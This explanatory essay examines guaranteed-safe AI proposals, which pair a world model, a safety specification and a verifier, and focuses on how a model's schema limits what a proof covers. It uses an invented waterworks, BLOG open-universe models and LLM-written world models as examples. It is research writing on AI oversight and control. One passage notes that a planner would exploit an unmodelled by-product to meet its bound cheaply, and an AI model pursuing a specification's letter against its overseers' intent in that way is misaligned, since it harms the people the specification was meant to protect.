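# Human-Auditable World Models in Guaranteed-Safe AI and the Schemas They Assume

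## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals ask of a world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals under which developers may not deploy a powerful AI system until they have strong evidence, ideally a mathematical proof, that its behaviour stays within agreed limits. The proof holds relative to an explicit model of the world in which the system will act. The approach comes from formal verification, in which engineers prove that a program or a chip has some property for every possible input. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named and defined the family. Seventeen researchers wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most prominent to warn of danger from advanced AI.

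Developers now rely mostly on tests and on red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. An engineer may conclude that the car probably fails less than once in a million miles, provided driving conditions stay the same. That estimate may no longer hold if human drivers become more aggressive around such cars as they get used to them. It depends on an assumption about other drivers that nobody had to write down. Guaranteed-safe proposals require developers to write down such assumptions so that others can read and dispute them.

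### The three components

The written assumptions make up the *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* formally defines which effects are acceptable, using the vocabulary of the world model. A *verifier* produces or checks the evidence that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model.

Suppose an AI sets the pumps, valves and treatment doses of a town's water supply. This example is invented, but Dalrymple and colleagues name water supply among the infrastructure they hope to secure. The world model describes how changing a dose affects the water at each tap. The specification might require a very high probability that no household receives water with any contaminant above its legal limit. The verifier checks an argument that the AI will meet this specification in every situation the world model allows.

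Definition 3.1 of the paper calls a system guaranteed safe if these three components together give it a quantitative safety guarantee, subject to three criteria:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier guarantees, in quantitative terms, that the AI satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. A proof will do, and so will a bound on the probability of failure or an estimate that converges on such a bound with more computation.
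3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the AI and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible it overapproximates them, which means that it allows for more than will actually happen.

A machine can check the second criterion. The third is much harder to pin down because it depends largely on what "relevant" means. On a narrow reading, it means relevant to the specification as written, so a model can pass even if it and the specification omit the same danger. On a broad reading, it means relevant to what the overseers had in mind when they wrote the specification, which no proof inside the model can establish. The broad reading is presumably the intended one, since the narrow one would make the guarantee worth very little. People must then judge whether the model has left anything out.

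An appendix restates the definition in symbols. Let $S$ be the set of possible states of the world, $A$ the set of actions open to the AI and $O$ the set of observations it might make. A policy $\pi$ maps the history of observations and actions so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model is then a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)),$$

which takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state. If the set has one member, the model is an ordinary probabilistic one. A larger set, for which the technical term is a *credal set*, serves where nobody can justify a single distribution. (This is Knightian uncertainty, as opposed to the Bayesian kind, which comes with probabilities.) A specification $\psi$ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and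 the verifier computes or estimates that number. The system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible range.

The AI itself can stay a black box. People don't have to read the proof either, because a program of a few hundred lines can check it, and they need only understand that program. They examine the specification and the world model instead. Dalrymple and colleagues defend this division of labour with an analogy from chess, whose rules are far simpler than any policy that plays it well. They expect that an interpretable model of a domain may likewise be much easier to build than an interpretable expert in it, though they call this an empirical question. Chess is a somewhat favourable example, because its rules, unlike those of a water supply, are complete by stipulation.

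### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Some properties of an AI can be proved directly, without a world model. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding document of a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), mentions adversarial robustness, roughly the property that a tiny change to an input does not flip the output. An engineer can state and prove this without referring to anything outside the network.

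Harm is different. Whether an instruction to open a valve harms anyone depends on what lies downstream of the valve, and the instruction itself contains no trace of that. Without a world model a verifier can establish only relations between inputs and outputs, whereas overseers care about the relation between outputs and what happens afterwards. Some of what they care about is not even observable. The sample specification in Dalrymple's thesis compares the actual course of events with one that never takes place:

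$$\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim \Omega}\big(\exists v{:}V\;\; \text{Harmed}(v)(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{AIController})(\omega)) \wedge \neg\,\text{Harmed}(v)(\text{WorldModel}(S \mapsto \text{DoNothing})(\omega))\big) < 10^{-4}$$

The condition compares two runs of the world model with the unknowns fixed at the same value $\omega$, one with the AI in control and one with a controller that does nothing. (The $S$ marks the slot in the model where the controller goes.) The probability that anyone comes to harm in the first run but not in the second must stay below one in ten thousand, taken over all the ways the unknowns might turn out.

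The formula begins by ranging over $V$, the collection of those who can be harmed. Before anyone can prove the bound, somebody has to decide what belongs in $V$ and what every other noun in a specification covers. Together these decisions make up the model's *schema*, which is the kinds of entity it declares, with their attributes and relations, much like the headings of a set of database tables. For the water supply, the schema might contain Household, Pipe and Contaminant. A Household would have an address and a number of residents, a Contaminant would have a legal limit, and a relation would record which Pipe supplies which Household.

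The specification can refer only to these things. If the engineers have entered lead as a Contaminant, the proof covers lead. It does not cover compounds they haven't entered, so the theorem remains true even if a factory upstream starts to discharge one and its concentration rises. The schema enters the formal definition through the set $S$, which the definition takes as given.

### Six levels of world model

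Only some kinds of world model have a schema that people can read. Dalrymple and colleagues rate the options from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked, not by whether a person could look inside and find named things. The right-hand column below covers this second question, with answers inferred from their descriptions.

| Level | What describes the world | Can people inspect named entities? |
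|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit. Assumptions lie in the training data and in how engineers built the AI | No |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | No, only the simulator's outputs |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models that humans have made | In part. Each generated model has variables to look at, but nobody need have reviewed them all |
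| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full | Yes |
| 4 | Models of real phenomena, with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws | Yes, if the abstract model uses human terms |
| 5 | No model. The specification must hold in every possible world | No, there is nothing to inspect |

A probabilistic causal model is a network of variables with rules for how each depends on its causes. A sound abstraction is a simpler model that allows every behaviour the detailed model can produce, and perhaps more.

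Legibility is absent at the bottom of the scale, highest in the middle, and absent again at Level 5, where a specification can succeed only if its truth does not depend on how the world works. Anyone who wants a guarantee about contaminated water, and also wants people to check what "contaminated" covers, is therefore limited to Levels 2 to 4. Only Level 3 includes a full human audit in its definition. At Level 4 a proof ties the model to physics, but physics does not determine which abstract terms are worth having. The paper also places hand-written models, such as those engineers use for aircraft controllers, at Level 4 or 5. This fits neither definition, because writing a model by hand does not prove it against physics, and Level 5 has no model.

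Engineers can write a world model by hand only where they know or control the surroundings. For systems that deal with human users, the economy or an ecosystem, Dalrymple and colleagues expect that machines will have to produce much of the model. Large language models could write it as a probabilistic program, which is code that represents uncertain quantities. Such code may be readable by default because language models learned from code that people wrote, and it would then count as Level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. Machines could also infer a distribution over theories from data, with some preference for theories that can be translated into ordinary language and back with little loss.

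People are the hardest part to model. The paper doubts that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate, since a program that predicted people that well would itself amount to a general AI. It proposes that the model instead list things each person might do, without predicting which they will choose, and that the verifier show that the specification holds whichever they do. This keeps the model readable but makes the guarantee harder to obtain. Engineers can also combine a strict model of the machinery with a looser model of the society around it.

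### The Open Agency Architecture

The scale does not specify who writes the model, who reviews it, or what happens when it changes. An earlier proposal, *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, covers these matters in more detail. Published in December 2022 by David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, it sets out a plan for using powerful AI without handing control to a single opaque agent. "Agency" here means an organisation with departments. Eric Drexler, whose Open Agency Model inspired the name, stresses that such an architecture describes roles and relationships, and that a very capable AI could in principle fill any of the roles.

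The plan separates three activities that an end-to-end trained AI would combine. AI services first learn a world model from scientific data and elicit what human stakeholders want. A planner then searches for policies that would satisfy those wishes well according to the model. A policy acts in real time only after this search. davidad points to MuZero, a game-playing program, as evidence that this separation need not reduce performance, though he acknowledges that nobody trained MuZero's internal model to be readable.

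Two kinds of AI service do most of the writing. *Modellers* generate descriptive models of real-world data and use them to develop a formal vocabulary that predicts well and that people can understand, which leaves people with something like code review. *Elicitors* help people express what they want in the formal language of the world model. Some modellers are adversarial and look for courses of events that the current model permits but that people would find very surprising. Adversarial elicitors look for outcomes that meet the stated wishes but that people would strongly disapprove of. A version-control system records each edit to the model, which stakeholders have reviewed it, and where they defer to one another or agree to disagree.

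In planning, a verified simulator tests candidate policies against the worst cases it can construct, and a bargaining procedure selects a policy that balances the stakeholders' interests. The stakeholders then decide by some form of vote whether to deploy it.

In the comments below the post, davidad describes the underlying principle as factoring learned information through human understanding. Whatever the AI has learned must pass through a model that people understand before it can have large effects on the world, and the designers discard the parts that do not fit. His Scientific Sufficiency Hypothesis is that enough will remain to be useful, which is still an open question.

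In the plan, people state their preferences in the terms of a particular world model, so when that model changes, the preferences "will need to be 'rebased'", a programmer's word for replaying old edits on top of a new version. Rebasing code is often routine, and software can usually flag conflicting edits. It is less clear what should flag a conflict when the meaning of a schema term such as Contaminant changes slightly from one year's model to the next.

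In March 2024 Dalrymple (davidad) added a note to the post saying that his ARIA thesis had made the draft "largely outdated", though he still regarded Safeguarded AI as an open agency architecture. The thesis keeps the division of roles and recasts it as a "gatekeeper". AI systems help write the world model and the specification, people review every change, another AI searches for a proof, and a controller goes into service only after a trusted checker accepts that proof. Because the whole arrangement relies on the world model as ground truth, Dalrymple insists that teams of humans audit it and that it be written in a language they can understand.

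Rather than write the schema himself, he aims for a "meta-ontology", a general language in which others can state what kinds of things their own domain contains. He cites the argument that hand-built descriptions of the world always prove too simple. ARIA's programme has since changed course, but in the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann keeps that aim and expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and assumptions that people must audit. So whoever models the water supply or the power grid, with AI assistance, has to choose which kinds of things the model contains.

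### Two questions

Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. The second is that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans reliably enough to be dangerous must operate in a world predictable enough to model. But the second reply shows at most that accurate models exist, and such a model might be unreadable to humans.

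They also calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for $n$ steps will be safe in reality with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this bound is about 90 per cent over a hundred steps and 37 per cent over a thousand. The formula is sound, but it requires a value for $\epsilon$, and it is hard to see how anyone would estimate the chance that the model lacks a kind of thing nobody has thought of.

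Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a survey of alignment research, says the approach does not depend on getting an AI to reveal what it privately knows, a well-known unsolved problem, but "does require that we solve ontology". This requirement raises two separate questions. One is whether the model is *faithful*, meaning that the behaviours it allows include what the real system does, in every respect the specification depends on. The other is whether it is *schema-stable*, meaning that the terms Household and Contaminant continue to refer to what the overseers meant by them as chemistry advances and the town changes.

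## What a schema fixes and what a safety specification takes from it

Whether a model is faithful and its terms are stable depends on what those terms refer to. Mathematical logic has a standard account of how a formal vocabulary refers to things, and we can use it to work out which facts a proof can reflect.

### Signatures, structures and truth

What a database designer would call a schema, a logician calls a *many-sorted signature*, "sort" being the logician's word for a kind. It has three parts:

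- a set of kinds, such as Pump and Household;
- function symbols, each with a declared kind for every argument and for its value (a function symbol with no arguments is a constant, which names a single entity);
- relation symbols, each with a declared kind for every argument.

A signature is a vocabulary, and a *structure* specifies what its symbols refer to. A structure assigns each kind $K$ a set $M_K$ of entities, each function symbol a function between these sets, and each relation symbol the list of cases in which the relation holds. If the schema is the headings of some database tables, a structure is one way of filling in the tables. The same headings can be used for a town of three households or one of thirty thousand.

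Sentences are true or false only in a structure. Suppose Feeds relates pumps to households. Then Feeds(p, h) is true in the structure $M$ if the list for Feeds contains that pump together with that household. "And", "or" and "not" work as they do in ordinary reasoning. For "every" and "some" the rules are

$$M \models \forall x{:}K\; \varphi(x) \quad\text{if } \varphi \text{ holds of every member of } M_K,$$
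$$M \models \exists x{:}K\; \varphi(x) \quad\text{if } \varphi \text{ holds of at least one member of } M_K,$$

where $M \models \varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in $M$. So "every" covers the members of $M_K$ and nothing else. Each variable carries a declared kind, and the language has no variable that ranges over everything there is. A claim about something of an undeclared kind does not come out false. Nobody can write it down in the first place, much as nobody can sort a spreadsheet by a column it lacks.

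Stuart Russell, in the review article *Unifying Logic and Probability* (2015), explains how probability enters. He calls each structure a possible world. A probability model gives every world a probability, and the probability of a sentence is the total for the worlds in which it is true:

$$P(\varphi) = \sum_{M \,\models\, \varphi} P(M).$$

(This version is for a countable collection of worlds; continuous quantities need an integral.) In a guaranteed-safe system with a readable schema, the states in the set $S$ are structures like these.

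### The waterworks

Take the invented waterworks again, now with a definite schema.

| Symbol | Declared as | What the engineers mean by it |
|---|---|---|
| Reservoir, Pump, Household | Kinds | The town's stores of treated water, its pumps, and the dwellings it supplies |
| Contaminant | Kind with exactly three members: lead, nitrate and chromium | Substances with a legal limit |
| conc | Function from a Household, a Contaminant and a Day to a number | The highest concentration in that household's water on that day |
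| limit | Function from a Contaminant to a number | Its legal limit |
| DrawsFrom | Relation between a Pump and a Reservoir | The pump takes water from the reservoir |
| Feeds | Relation between a Pump and a Household | The pump sends water to the household |

Days and numbers come built in, so that one structure can record a whole history of the town. Let Safe be the sentence

$$\forall h{:}\text{Household}\;\; \forall c{:}\text{Contaminant}\;\; \forall t{:}\text{Day}\;\; \big(t \le 30 \rightarrow \text{conc}(h,c,t) \le \text{limit}(c)\big).$$

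The safety specification requires that $P(\neg\,\text{Safe}) \le 10^{-6}$ under every probability distribution the world model allows, where $\neg\,\text{Safe}$ means that at least one household exceeds at least one contaminant's limit within 30 days.

Because Contaminant has three members, "every contaminant" is shorthand for three separate conditions, one each about lead, nitrate and chromium. Suppose the AI raises the dose of a treatment chemical that keeps lead from dissolving, and this chemical reacts with plant matter in the reservoir to form a toxic by-product, X. Two histories of the town could agree on everything in the table even if the water contained no X in one and a poisonous amount in the other. The same structure would describe both histories, and Safe has only one truth value in that structure, so if Safe is true of the healthy town, it is also true of the poisoned one. X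 cannot change the probability of Safe either, because the model assigns probabilities to structures. The theorem would therefore still hold even if X made people ill.

X could still be detected indirectly. If it also corroded the pipes and released lead, the town might exceed the lead limit when the model predicted it wouldn't, and a lead sensor could reveal the error. A by-product that doesn't affect any listed quantity can't be detected this way. A planner searching for the cheapest policy within the bound will also choose one that produces X if it is cheaper, since X doesn't affect the score.

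One repair is to replace the list with a definition, so that a contaminant is any substance toxic to people. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for something like this, since their specifications may contain neural networks that represent concepts too hard to define by hand. The schema would then need a kind Substance with X among its members, and a predicate Toxic that gives the right answer for X. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, which people would have to infer from data even with a perfect model of physical dynamics. There is also some reason to keep a schema small, since a more abstract description can make specifications easier to express and proofs easier to find, though its predictions may be less accurate.

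### Four assumptions behind a proof

For a proof about Safe to mean that the town's water is safe, at least four further things must be true. This four-part division is original to this reference.

1. *Coverage*: everything that can do harm, and everyone it can harm, falls under a declared kind.
2. *Individuation*: the model has one entity for each real one, neither merging two nor counting one twice.
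3. *Constant reference*: each term continues to refer to what it referred to when the overseers approved it.
4. *Common reading*: the people who wrote the model and the people who audit it understand its terms in the same way.

Coverage fails for the by-product, and it can also fail for victims. Lead is on the list, but a child who drinks it from a school fountain does not make Safe false, because a school is not a dwelling.

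Individuation can fail because of an ordinary record-keeping error. The control room lists the standby pump as P7, and the maintenance department lists it as P12. An engineer merges the two lists, and the model now has two standby pumps where the town has one. If contaminated water reaches households only when every standby pump fails, and each pump has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing within 30 days, the model calculates a risk of one in a million, which just meets the specification. The real risk is one in a thousand. Engineers often multiply the failure probabilities of redundant parts in this way, and Dalrymple and colleagues cite the method as a legitimate way to strengthen a safety estimate if the failures are independent. Here they are not, because both entries describe the same pump.

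A change in the world can break constant reference while the model stays the same. When the engineers wrote the model, every Reservoir was a covered tank, and the model's contamination rates came from covered tanks. During a drought years later, the operators start drawing water from an open basin and enter it as a Reservoir because the software offers no better heading. The checker still accepts the old proof, although "Reservoir" now includes a basin exposed to birds and road runoff.

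The phrase "that household's water" in the table shows how common reading can fail. It may refer to the water at the property boundary, where the utility's pipes end and its sensors are. An auditor may take it to mean water from the kitchen tap. In a house with old lead pipes, most of the lead enters between those two points. The auditor would then approve a specification that the system does meet, mistakenly believing that it protects people from this lead.

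Only some of these failures violate the two properties a world model ought to have. The duplicate pump makes the model unfaithful, because the model badly understates how often the real system loses all its standby capacity. The open basin is a failure of schema stability. But the by-product and the kitchen tap can cause harm even if the model is faithful and its terms never drift, because the overseers were wrong about what the specification covered.

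### When nobody knows how many things there are

Computer scientists have a well-developed remedy for only one of the four assumptions, individuation. Russell distinguishes closed languages from open ones by two conditions: *unique names*, which means that different terms always refer to different objects, and *domain closure*, which means that every object has a term that names it. A *closed schema* imposes both, so it fixes the list of individuals as well as the kinds. In his example, records show Bill as the father of William and of Junior. A database will count two children. Without the two conditions, Bill may have one child with two names, or any larger number of children.

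An *open-universe model* drops both conditions. It fixes the kinds of entity but leaves open how many of each kind exist and which observations refer to the same entity. *BLOG* (Milch, Marthi and colleagues, 2005) introduced the best-known language for writing such models, BLOG, short for Bayesian logic. Every BLOG model that meets conditions ruling out circular dependence specifies a single probability distribution over structures, even though the structures may contain different numbers of objects.

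The language comes with a standard example about bibliographies. Online indexes build their records from the reference lists of papers, which abbreviate names and contain typing errors. In 2002 the index CiteSeer credited Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote a popular textbook together, with more than 120 distinct books. Milch and Russell (2007), in *First-Order Probabilistic Languages*, go through a model of the problem line by line. It describes how a world of papers and citations might have come about:

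1. Type declarations introduce three kinds: researcher, publication and citation.
2. A further line guarantees that four citations exist. These are the strings of text that the system has in hand.
3. A *number statement* draws a number from a probability distribution and adds that many researchers to the world. Each receives a name.
4. Another number statement adds publications, each with a title and with authors chosen from among the researchers.
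5. *Dependency statements* then choose, for each citation, the publication it cites, and generate its text from the title and the authors' names, with errors.

The identity of the cited works is uncertain. The terms "the publication that citation 1 cites" and "the publication that citation 2 cites" refer to the same publication in some worlds. An inference program infers from the four strings which worlds most likely produced them. By Russell's account, a version of this model made between a half and a third as many errors as CiteSeer on four standard test sets, without labelled examples.

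The waterworks needs the same technique for leaks. When pressure drops in a water main, groundwater can seep in through a leak, so the contamination risk depends on leaks that nobody has found. A simplified BLOG model for one district might read:

```
type Leak; type Report; type Street;
guaranteed Street S1, ..., S10;
guaranteed Report R1, R2;
#Leak ~ Uniform(1, 2, 3);
random Street Location(Leak l) ~ Uniform({Street s});
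random Leak Source(Report r) ~ Uniform({Leak l});
```

There are one, two or three leaks, with equal probability. Each lies in one of ten streets, and each of two reports comes from a leak chosen at random and correctly names its street. Suppose that both reports name the same street. They may concern one leak, or two leaks that happen to lie in the same street. If the district has $n$ leaks, both reports come from the same one with probability $1/n$. The probability that they name the same street is therefore

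$$\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\frac{1}{10}.$$

Bayes' rule multiplies this by the prior probability of $n$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

| Number of leaks | Prior probability | Probability that the reports match | Probability after a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

The two reports concern the same leak with probability 0.94. The district still has at least one unreported leak with probability 0.46, so the repair crew should keep looking. If the reports had named different streets, a single leak would be impossible, and the probabilities of two and three leaks would be 0.43 and 0.57. A closed database that files each report as a separate leak would count two leaks in either case.

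The upper limit of three only keeps the arithmetic short. *Probabilistic Programming Concepts* (2013) models an unknown number of balls in an urn with a Poisson distribution with a mean of six, which has no upper limit. A specification that begins "for every leak" then covers undetected leaks.

The technique also works at scale. NET-VISA is an open-universe model that Russell and others built to look for nuclear tests. It infers an unknown number of seismic events from the signals at a worldwide network of stations, where about 90 per cent of detections are false alarms. Of the 27,294 events between magnitude 3 and 4 in 2009, the United Nations' automated bulletin missed 27.4 per cent, while NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent.

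Probabilistic languages that attach weights to combinations of facts, instead of using conditional probabilities, can go wrong when the population changes. Milch and Russell illustrate this with researchers and their papers. One researcher in five is brilliant, and brilliant researchers get more papers accepted. A weighted model trained on researchers with one paper each can reproduce these figures exactly. But if a researcher has a second paper, the model applies its learned weights twice. The probability that the researcher is brilliant then falls to $0.2^2/(0.2^2+0.8^2)$, or about 6 per cent, before anyone knows whether either paper was accepted. A model of a growing town has to avoid this sort of error, or its estimates will shift without justification whenever a new street of houses is added. BLOG avoids it by using conditional probabilities.

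### Unknown objects, known kinds

These models leave the number of objects open, but every object must have a type declared at the top of the model. *General-Purpose MCMC Inference over Relational Structures* (2012) describes how BLOG represents each object created by a number statement as a pair of a type and a serial number, such as (Leak, 1) or (Leak, 2). A model can therefore contain any number of leaks, but it cannot contain an object of an undeclared type, because the type is part of the object's identity.

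Russell compares inference about unseen objects to the discovery of Neptune, whose existence astronomers deduced from observations of Uranus. The comparison is good, but it also shows the limit of such inference, since astronomers already had the kind Planet and knew the laws that planets obey.

BLOG can cover the by-product if the engineers replace the fixed list of three contaminants with a number statement for Contaminant. X then becomes an unknown object of a known kind, and the quantifier in Safe covers it. But someone has to supply a probability that an unlisted contaminant exists and exceeds a safe level within 30 days, and the specification allows only one in a million for all dangers together. If the engineers enter a larger figure, the AI can't satisfy the specification unless its choices can bring that figure down. To support a smaller one from experience, they would need a very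 long record. A standard rule of thumb is that $n$ trials without an incident give 95 per cent confidence that the risk per trial is below about $3/n$. The engineers would therefore need three million incident-free periods of 30 days, or about 250 years of operation in each of a thousand similar towns. This also assumes that someone would have noticed an incident. Chemists could argue for a small figure from what they know about particular reactions, but then they could name the compounds and put them on the list.

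Other dangers do not fit the kind at all. In the waterworks model, a contaminant is a quantity that enters the water and becomes diluted as the water mixes. A bacterium that multiplies in warm pipes does not follow those laws, even if the engineers classify it as a Contaminant.

Leaving a kind out of the schema can also distort inferences about the kinds it includes. Bayesian inference divides all the probability among the worlds the schema can describe, however badly they all fit the evidence. Suppose X gives the water an odd taste and residents complain. If the model contains only two possible causes of an odd taste, leaks and stale water in a reservoir, each complaint raises the probability of one or both, and the utility may dig up sound pipes to look for leaks.

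Milch and Russell wrote in 2007 that getting a learning system to invent the missing kind by itself was an open problem. Learning algorithms, they note, typically take the object types as given. In the bibliographic example, certain phrases recur after the titles of papers, and a system might explain them by supposing that conferences exist. Programs could already invent types in a simple way, by grouping observed objects into clusters and treating the clusters as objects of a new type, but people had decided beforehand what part the new type would play in the model. It is harder for a system to discover that the model needs something new and what it should do there. Russell wrote in his 2015 article that little was known about how to make the search for new predicates and functions computationally feasible.

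### World models that machines write as programs

Since then, large language models have become good at programming, and several systems use them to write world models as code. Guaranteed-safe AI proposals rely on machines to write much of the world model where people cannot, so it matters whether these systems choose for themselves what kinds of things the model contains.

Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, had a language model study short stretches of video-game play and write many small Python programs, each of which captures one regularity. One might state that a player who touches a skull dies, another that pressing left moves the player left at a certain speed. Each program $p_i$ counts as a probability distribution over what happens next. The system multiplies them together with learned weights $\theta_i$,

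$$p(\text{next observation} \mid \text{history}) \;\propto\; \prod_i p_i(\text{next observation} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i},$$

and deletes the programs whose weights fall close to zero. It repeats the process as new observations come in. For one game the result ran to more than 4,000 lines.

The test used two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. A Pong score is the difference in points when one side reaches 21. In Montezuma's Revenge, which is notoriously hard for learning systems, the player has to climb ladders and avoid skulls to fetch a key, and a positive score means that the player got it. For each game the system received a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames, and in Montezuma's Revenge the demonstrator never scored. A planner then used the learned model to choose moves. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also built an altered version of each game, for which they gave no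 demonstration. Altered Pong has three balls and three opponents.

| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma's Revenge | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | −20.67 | −20.00 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder, which writes one single program as its model | −17.00 | −19.00 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with a planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, a standard learning method without a world model, after 20 million steps | 17.00 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |

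PoE-World still loses at Pong, though less heavily than the other methods that learn from little data. Its success at Montezuma's Revenge is more striking, but it is less consistent than the scores suggest. In a separate count of nine attempts, PoE-World fetched the key five times in the original game and four times in the altered one. Its prediction of the next observation was exactly right on 31 per cent of randomly chosen frames from the original game, against 10 per cent for WorldCoder. WorldCoder's model also included an ability to fire bullets, which the game doesn't have.

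PoE-World does not learn its object types. A separate program, OCAtari, turns each frame into a list of objects with a category, a position and a speed. OCAtari was not reliable enough, so the researchers had to modify it by hand for each game, which is why they did not attempt the full range of Atari games. The altered versions of the games add objects and rearrange them, but use only types that appeared in the demonstrations. They test whether a learned model can handle new individuals of known types, which BLOG can also do.

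A later system, OneLife, does not need demonstrations. In *One Life to Learn*, Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) let an agent explore a survival game for a single episode, with no external goals or rewards. A language model then proposes laws, each with a condition for when it applies and an effect on a few attributes, such as the position of a zombie. As in PoE-World, the system fits a weight to each law. To test the result, the researchers scripted scenes that exercise each mechanic of the game and mixed the true next state with false ones that broke the rules in some small way, with 7 to 11 candidates in each case. OneLife gave the highest probability to the true state 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 10.8 per cent using PoE-World's method for fitting the weights and 8.5 per cent for random guessing. On a measure that gives partial credit for ranking the true state highly, OneLife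 did better than the PoE-World method in 16 of 23 scenarios. It also picked the better of two plans in all three planning tasks.

These results are respectable for learning from one episode, but the model fails to identify the true outcome four times out of five, and a specification for a waterworks may allow only one failure in a million. The kinds of object are again an input. OneLife learns how zombies move, but the data it receives already includes Zombie as a category. Khan and colleagues rewrote an existing game, Crafter, to give the learner its complete state as a structured list of objects and attributes. They did this because, they note, earlier work on symbolic world models commonly assumes access to such a state, and few environments provide one. They also told the exploring agent in general terms what games of this type contain, such as hostile creatures and resources to collect.

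Two systems put the boundary in slightly different places. *Mind-Studio* (2026) generates a game model from a "skill file" that sets out the layout, the meaning of each action and the conventions of the domain. Another program can fill in this file from screen pixels, so people need not supply all of it. *Object-Centric Environment Modeling for Agentic Tasks* (2026) comes closer to learning a schema. Its agent maintains a shared program that defines the persistent entities in its surroundings and the mechanisms that govern them, and it can update this program as it gains experience.

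Suppose a system of this kind ran the waterworks, noticed the odd taste, and correctly added a class called By-product to its world model. Its predictions would improve, but the safety specification would still begin "for every household and every contaminant", and neither quantifier would cover the new class until somebody rewrote it.

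## How a simplified model can still be faithful

A usable world model of a waterworks cannot track every molecule, so it leaves out almost everything about the real system. It can still be faithful if it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows things that can't. The precise test is sound abstraction, which Dalrymple and colleagues define in a footnote. A Level 4 world model must be a sound abstraction of physics.

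The definition compares a detailed model with an abstract one. The detailed model has a set of states $X$ and a rule $f$ that gives, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. The abstract model has a smaller set of states $A$ and a rule $g$ of its own. An abstraction relation $a$ links each detailed state to the abstract states that describe it. The abstraction is sound if

$$f \circ a \preceq a \circ g,$$

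with each side read from left to right. On the left, the detailed system takes a step, and an observer then describes the result in abstract terms. On the right, the observer describes the starting state first, and the abstract model takes the step. The sign $\preceq$ means that the right-hand side includes every result the left-hand side can produce. (The footnote has $g$ return a single distribution. The condition is more useful if $g$ may return a set of them, as world models do in the paper's formal definition.)

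The idea is easier to see without probabilities. Let $F(x)$ be the set of detailed states that can follow $x$, let $G(s)$ be the set of abstract states that can follow $s$, and let $\alpha(x)$ be the abstract state that describes $x$. The abstraction is sound if, for every $x$ and $x'$,

$$x' \in F(x) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(x') \in G(\alpha(x)).$$

Every path the real system can take then has a counterpart in the abstract model. If no abstract path leads to a bad state, no real path does either. But an abstract path to a bad state may have no real counterpart, in which case it is a false alarm.

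### A tank with three levels

Suppose a controller records only whether the water in a tank is low (under 20 cm), normal (20 to 90 cm) or overflowing (above 90 cm). The water rises by at most 7 cm per time step while the inlet pump runs and does not rise while the pump is off.

From 88 cm, one step of pumping can raise the water to 95 cm, so a sound model must allow a step from "normal" to "overflowing" whenever the pump runs. The real tank needs at least nine steps to overflow from 30 cm, but "normal" covers both levels, so the model allows an overflow in one step from there too. A verifier that relies on this model can't approve a controller unless it pumps only when the water is low. Such a controller is safe, but it never fills the tank beyond 27 cm.

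The engineers can fix this by splitting "normal" at 83 cm. From any level up to 83 cm, one step reaches at most 90 cm, which is not an overflow. The model now rules out an overflow from the lower part and keeps the warning for the upper part. This extra abstract state lets the verifier approve a controller that pumps until the water passes 83 cm.

Some false alarms remain. If the pump jams in the "on" position, the new model allows an overflow from 30 cm after two steps, because the level can enter the upper part in one step and overflow in the next. To get the time to overflow right, the engineers would need ten bands of 7 cm each. A specification for ordinary pumping does not require that many bands, but one for how quickly someone must reach a jammed pump probably does.

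### From possibilities to probabilities

Most specifications in guaranteed-safe proposals limit a probability. The usual model for such problems is a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability distribution over the next state for each state and action. In an abstract model, a single distribution may not fit, because one abstract state covers many detailed ones. Suppose the water level is equally likely to rise by any amount from 0 to 7 cm in one step of pumping. The tank then overflows with probability 0.14 if the level starts at 84 cm and 0.86 if it starts at 89 cm.

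An *interval Markov decision process* gives each transition a lower and an upper bound instead. To find a safe controller, a program supposes that an adversary picks the worst distribution within the bounds at every step. If $\Gamma_{s,a}$ is the set of distributions that fit the bounds for action $a$ in state $s$, the program computes

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_{a}\; \min_{\gamma \in \Gamma_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} \gamma(s')\, p_k(s'),$$

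starting with $p_0 = 1$ in goal states and 0 elsewhere. The result $p_k(s)$ is the probability of reaching a goal within $k$ steps, without passing through an unsafe state, that the controller can guarantee from $s$. If the intervals are sound, the real system does at least as well.

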